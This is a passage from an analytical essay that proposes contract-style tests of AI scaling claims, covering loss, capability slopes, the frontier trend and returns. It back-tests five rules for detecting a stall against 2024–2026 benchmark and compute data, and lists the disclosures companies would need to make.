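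- **Token budget and tools.** Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple software, while the best public system known to use the model scored 62.2%. The contract fixes the software and the budget for every model.
- **Judges.** The parties name a person to settle disputes, a replacement and a deadline for the verdict. If an AI model marks any of the answers, they should freeze its version too, since Costa cites evidence that the same answers can get different scores from a different AI judge.
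- **Dates.** The contract lists every reading, and requires the final result to hold on at least two dates a few months apart.
- **Excuses.** The contract lists the acceptable excuses and their checks, for sceptics as well as believers. A believer may blame a shortage of hard benchmarks only if fewer than an agreed number are still in the 20% to 80% band, and a sceptic may blame leaked questions for a good result only if scores fall on new ones. Each side gets one repair and three months to complete it.

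Qualitative predictions also need a threshold set in advance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a forecaster's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction had seemed clearly wrong after a series of AI proofs, but judging it was more ambiguous than the forecaster had assumed.

A rehearsal can catch most such ambiguities before any money is at stake. One party invents three series of scores, one in which progress continues at the same rate, one in which the rate halves and one in which it doubles. The invented data also omit some compute figures and include a model tested two weeks late. Both parties and the judge then work out the verdicts separately. If their answers differ on any series, they need to rewrite the contract before signing it.

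## A complete test, tried on the record of 2023 to 2026

The specification below combines the thresholds, compute definitions and data sources in one contract. It is an illustration, and several of its numbers are based on little data, so people who disagree about scaling would have to negotiate their own.

| Claim | Measure | Compute counted | Prediction | Failing result | Date | Data source | Who could supply the data |
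|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Bits per byte on a shared held-out text | Pretraining only | Final loss falls within a range registered before the run | Loss above the range, after one permitted repair | End of the run, by December 2027 | Registered forecast and final loss | The developer, checked by an outside evaluator |
| Capability | ECI scores for six sizes of one recipe | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8 points per tenfold increase | Fewer than 6 points per tenfold increase | December 2027 | A saved version of the index | A developer of open-weight models, with Epoch AI |
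| Frontier trend | Gain in each company's best ECI score since June 2026 | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 23 points per tenfold increase | More than 6.5 points below or above the prediction | December 2027, confirmed in March 2028 | The index and the ratio of new to old compute | Epoch AI for scores, the companies or their evaluators for compute |
| Returns | Extra revenue from a larger model | Final run and serving customers, in FLOP and dollars | Extra revenue covers the extra cost | Extra revenue falls short of the extra cost | Two years after launch | Accounts for each model | The company and its auditor |

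For the loss claim, the run should use at least 100 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder. The upper limit on its loss must also exceed the forecast by less than the reduction in loss expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Otherwise a run could pass with the loss expected from a tenth of its compute.

The capability prediction comes from Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI scores the version with 8 billion parameters at 115.4 and the one with 405 billion at 129.0. Meta trained both on the same text, so the larger one took about 51 times the pretraining compute. The score therefore rose 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The rate was only 4.6 points between the two largest versions, perhaps because of noise or because the largest had too little text for its size. The contract should therefore require a constant ratio of text to parameters.

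Six sizes, each with 3.2 times the compute of the one below, would span a factor of about 316. If each score is off by about 2.4 points, as in the earlier threshold calculation, the measured slope has a standard error of about 1.15 points. A threshold of 6 is far enough from both the predicted rate of 8 and half that rate, 4, to keep each kind of error at about 5%. Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results, so the developer has to run every size on enough of the same tests.

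The frontier-trend prediction is almost three times as large because it includes the gains from better methods, which have usually arrived along with more compute. The margin of 6.5 points is half the distance between the two thresholds calculated earlier for December 2027. One company has fewer past records than the whole field, so its margin would probably be wider.

Compute also has to grow about eightfold by then, a rate of fourfold a year, for the test to distinguish the full gain from half of it. That growth isn't guaranteed. In Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI thought a model a hundred times larger every three years might be feasible, but would require compute to grow fivefold each year, which he considered ambitious.

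### Four verdicts

Each claim can receive one of four verdicts, but the same verdict doesn't have the same consequence for every claim.

| Claim | Holds | Capability fell behind compute | Capability ran ahead of compute | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss within the range | Loss above the range: claim refuted | Loss below the range: claim stands, but the curve needs refitting | No run of the required size |
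| Capability | 6 to 10 points per tenfold increase | Below 6: claim refuted | Above 10: claim stands, but the forecast was too low | Too few sizes, or the recipe changed |
| Frontier trend | Within 6.5 points of the prediction | More than 6.5 below: claim refuted | More than 6.5 above: claim refuted | Compute ratio unknown, or growth too small |
| Returns | Extra revenue covers the extra cost | Extra revenue falls short: claim refuted | More than twice the extra cost: claim stands | No accounts for each model |

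For the loss claim, "capability" in the column headings means the ability to predict text. If two agreed methods of analysis give different answers, or a sequential test reaches its final date without a result, the verdict is also "not tested", and the reason is recorded.

Suppose a company's compute doubles while its best score rises by 25 points. The frontier-trend claim predicts a gain of 23 × log₁₀ 2, or about 7 points. The actual gain is 18 points higher, so something other than larger training runs must have produced most of it. This refutes the claim that capability and compute rise in step, even though the score is still rising.

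The same company might then train six sizes with its new recipe and find that each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points. The capability claim would hold, because it is about what compute adds when the recipe stays fixed. Better methods can raise the scores of all six sizes without making extra compute less useful. The loss claim would hold for the same reason. Even a run that ends below its forecast range shows only that the fitted curve was too pessimistic, not that more compute has stopped lowering loss.

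The minimum growth in compute is therefore required only for a finding that capability fell behind. If compute hardly grew, the claim didn't predict a large gain in capability, so a small gain doesn't contradict it. A large gain does, so "ran ahead" remains possible even if compute stood still. The exception is a pause that the company registered in advance, because a scheduling decision then explains why compute didn't grow.

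### Five rules on three dates

Simpler rules can be tried on the past. Here are five:

- **Launches:** announce a stall if reviewers and insiders mostly call the newest flagship disappointing.
- **One benchmark:** announce a stall if the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 has risen by less than 5 points in six months.
- **Frontier loss:** announce a stall if the best loss among OpenAI's released models has fallen by less than 0.01 in a year.
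- **Index slope:** announce a stall if the best ECI score has risen in a year by less than half its earlier pace, and an acceleration if it has risen by more than double.
- **Index against compute:** announce a stall if the gain in ECI is more than 6.5 points below the 23 points predicted for each tenfold increase in compute.

An announcement counts as right if the index matches it over the following year. The best ECI score rose by 16.4 points in the year after November 2024 and by 12.5 in the year after August 2025, so anyone who announced a stall in either month was wrong. An announcement made in November 2026 can't be judged until November 2027.

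| Rule | November 2024 | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | Stall (wrong) | Stall (wrong) | No stall |
| One benchmark | Could not run | Could not run | No stall |
| Frontier loss | Stall (wrong), but only OpenAI could run it | No stall (right), but only OpenAI could run it | No stall |
| Index slope | No stall (right), but only in hindsight | Acceleration, but only in hindsight | No stall, on scores up to August |
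| Index against compute | Could not run | No reliable verdict | Could not run |

On the first two dates, the launch rule was the only one of the five that outsiders could apply, and it gave the wrong answer both times.

In November 2024, people who followed launches had to rely on leaks about Orion and the absence of new large models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that Google had announced its last large model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a year earlier, and that Anthropic had removed the promised date for Claude 3.5 Opus from its website. It also relayed an explanation from the research firm SemiAnalysis under which the missing Opus launch could have been a sign of success. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished Opus, found that it scaled as expected, and used it to generate training data for the smaller Sonnet. Customers paid $75 per million output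 tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so a company that could move most of the ability into the cheaper model had little reason to sell the expensive one.

**FrontierMath Tier 4** didn't exist in November 2024 and was only a month old in August 2025. In November 2026 the rule indicates no stall, because the best score had risen from 31% in January to 97.6% in September. But only one counted problem remained unsolved, so the rule will indicate a stall by spring 2027, whatever happens to capability.

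Another benchmark would already have given a false alarm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results. AI systems succeeded on it about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. That was March 2026 at the latest, so by November the best score had been flat for more than six months.

OpenAI's best loss fell by about 0.006 in the year to November 2024, from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-4o's 0.904. It fell by 0.028 in the year to August 2025, because of GPT-4.5, and by 0.115 in the year to November 2026. Outsiders could not have applied the rule on the first two dates, because OpenAI did not publish these figures until November 2026.

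### The arithmetic of the index rule

Epoch AI's estimate of the pace before its break in April 2024 was 8.3 points a year. Half of this is 4.15 points and double is 16.6. The rule compares the best score on a given date with the best score a year earlier, using Epoch AI's scores:

| Date | Best score | Best score a year earlier | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | 130.00 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 126.19 (GPT-4) | 3.81 | Stall |
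| End of November 2024 | 136.64 (o1-mini) | 126.19 (GPT-4) | 10.45 | No stall |
| End of August 2025 | 150.00 (GPT-5) | 130.00 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.00 | Acceleration |
| End of August 2026 | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | 150.00 (GPT-5) | 12.48 | No stall |

The extra row for August 2024 shows how much the rule's result depends on the choice of dates. From mid-March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, until 12 September, the twelve-month gain stayed between 0.3 and 3.8 points. Anyone applying the rule during those six months would have concluded that progress had stalled, just before the fastest progress on record. That conclusion would have been accurate about the previous year, since no company had improved much on GPT-4, but a poor prediction of the next.

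By November, the result no longer depended on reasoning models. Without o1-mini and o1-preview, the best score would have been the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 134.29, and the gain of 8.1 points would still have roughly matched the old pace.

Anthropic's index, the AECI, fills the gap in Epoch AI's data for autumn 2026. The best released Claude model in November, Fable 5.2, scored 9.5 points higher than the best in June, Fable 5, a rate of about 23 points a year. That is 1.7 times the 13.6 points a year of Anthropic's earlier trend line, so under the rule it counts as neither a stall nor an acceleration.

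Lowering the limit for acceleration would change this answer, as would choosing different models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores with only public models, with only the largest model family at each time, and with no trend lines. dprkay's preferred explanation is a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's figure of 1.9 includes internal models, while Zvi allows that the public models alone could fit one jump with no lasting change of pace. If the limit were 1.5 instead of 2, METR's and dprkay's figures would both count as acceleration, but someone who counted only public models might not find any.

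### Adding compute to the rule

The rule that compares the index with compute couldn't give a verdict in November 2024, because OpenAI had published no training compute for o1-mini. For August 2025, Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-5 allows a rough calculation:

1. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, so compute grew 3.3 times.
2. The predicted gain is 23 × log₁₀ 3.3, or about 12 points.
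3. The actual gain was 150.00 − 126.19, or about 24 points, which is 12 more than predicted.

By these figures, capability rose more than predicted from compute, but the compute estimate for GPT-5 is very uncertain. At the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, compute didn't grow, so the whole 24-point gain is excess. At the upper end, compute grew tenfold, the predicted gain is 23 points, and the claim holds. The true excess is also smaller if the estimate leaves out some of GPT-5's reinforcement learning.

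The prediction of 23 points relies on hindsight, because it uses the pace since September 2024. Someone using the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year, with the same fourfold growth in compute, would have expected about 14 points per tenfold increase. GPT-5 would then have scored 10 points above the prediction, even at the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate. The choice of baseline matters as much here as the missing compute figure.

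In November 2026, the rule again produced no verdict. Costa had found no compute estimate for any closed 2026 model in the audit, and Sam McCandlish's December statement gave only an upper limit for most of Anthropic's.

### Hindsight flatters these rules

All five rules were easier to write in December 2026 than they would have been beforehand, and this exercise makes them look better than they are. The pace of 8.3 points comes from an analysis of data up to December 2025, whose breakpoint was chosen for best fit. Epoch AI built the index after most of these models had appeared, and set its scale using GPT-5. The index rule also has an unfair advantage because it is judged by the index itself.

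More importantly, capability didn't stall in the year after either of the first two dates, so someone who always answered "no stall" would have been right both times. The trial can expose false alarms, but it can't show that any of these rules would detect a real stall. To test that, the parties need simulated records in which progress slows, like those in the rehearsal described earlier, and then a forecast of results nobody has seen.

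### Loss on its curve, a slower index and no compute figure

Suppose that in December 2027 the full specification is applied to an awkward set of results, invented here for illustration. A company registered a forecast of 0.310 to 0.318 bits per byte for its new base model, and the final loss was 0.315. An outside evaluator confirmed that the run was more than 100 times larger than any run in the ladder. But the company hasn't disclosed the run's compute or how it compares with the previous flagship's. The company's best ECI score has risen by only 8 points in 18 months, compared with 21 on the old trend.

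A sceptic would say that lower loss no longer brings capability, while a believer would point to the successful forecast and suggest that the company used its chips for something else. The specification deals with the claims separately.

The loss claim **holds**, because the loss was within the registered range. The capability claim is **not tested**, because the company trained only one size with the new recipe. The returns claim is also **not tested**, because two years haven't passed since the launch.

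The verdict on the frontier trend depends on the missing number:

| Growth in training compute | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Verdict if the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 8 points | Capability ran ahead |
| Twofold | 7 points | 8 points | Not tested, because compute grew too little |
| Eightfold | 21 points | 8 points | Capability fell behind |

The same 8 points could refute the claim in either direction or provide no evidence about it, depending on the compute ratio. Outsiders can't work out that ratio from the two models' losses, because the recipe changed between them. So the frontier-trend claim is also **not tested**. If the company later discloses the ratio, the judge can put it into the agreed formula and replace the verdict.

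Loss and capability can move differently, as they did in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but capability indices didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. The hypothesis comes from a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

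If the same thing happened in the invented case, the extra compute could have produced a better base model that gained less from long reasoning. The parties could check by running the old and new models at several token budgets. If the new model was well ahead at small budgets but less so at large ones, that would support METR's explanation. This result would help the company find what went wrong, but it wouldn't supply the missing compute figure or change the verdict.

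### What companies would need to disclose

Outsiders could run most of this test with three additional kinds of information.

The frontier-trend test needs the ratio of the new flagship's training compute to the old one's, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately. A 20% error in the ratio would shift the prediction by only about 2 points.

Companies should already be able to calculate this. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for safety obligations, so a developer near the threshold has to count the FLOP it uses. The obstacle to disclosure is competition. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure brings a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become important enough to justify it.

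An upper limit on the newer model's training compute can sometimes be enough for the test. Suppose an older model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its successor took less than 10^26, both including reinforcement learning. Compute at most doubled, so the predicted gain is at most 7 points, and a gain of 20 would show that capability rose more than the added compute predicts. Anthropic has disclosed upper limits for both older and newer models. Willison (2025) quotes a note in which the management professor Ethan Mollick reports hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic would also need to give a lower limit for the older model, because two upper limits don't show how much compute grew from one model to the next.

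**Loss on a shared text.** Each company would report bits per byte on text that none had trained on, along with the forecast it registered before the run. Microsoft's test of its base model on OpenAI's code shows that companies can share a test set. An outside evaluator could hold the text and run the models, so no company would have to give the text to competitors.

**Scores for several sizes of one recipe.** Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained each combination at several scales, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A company that kept the architecture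 fixed but used better data for its larger models could therefore mistake much of the effect of data for an effect of compute.

Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP, so only a well-funded developer could do the same near the frontier. An open-weight developer could publish models of all six sizes for anyone to test, while a closed laboratory could let an evaluator score them privately and publish only the slope and its margin of error.

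Evaluators already have some of the necessary access. METR has examined Anthropic's internal data, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting outside evaluators. To avoid redactions like those in METR's study, the company should agree by contract, before its training run begins, which figures an evaluator may publish.
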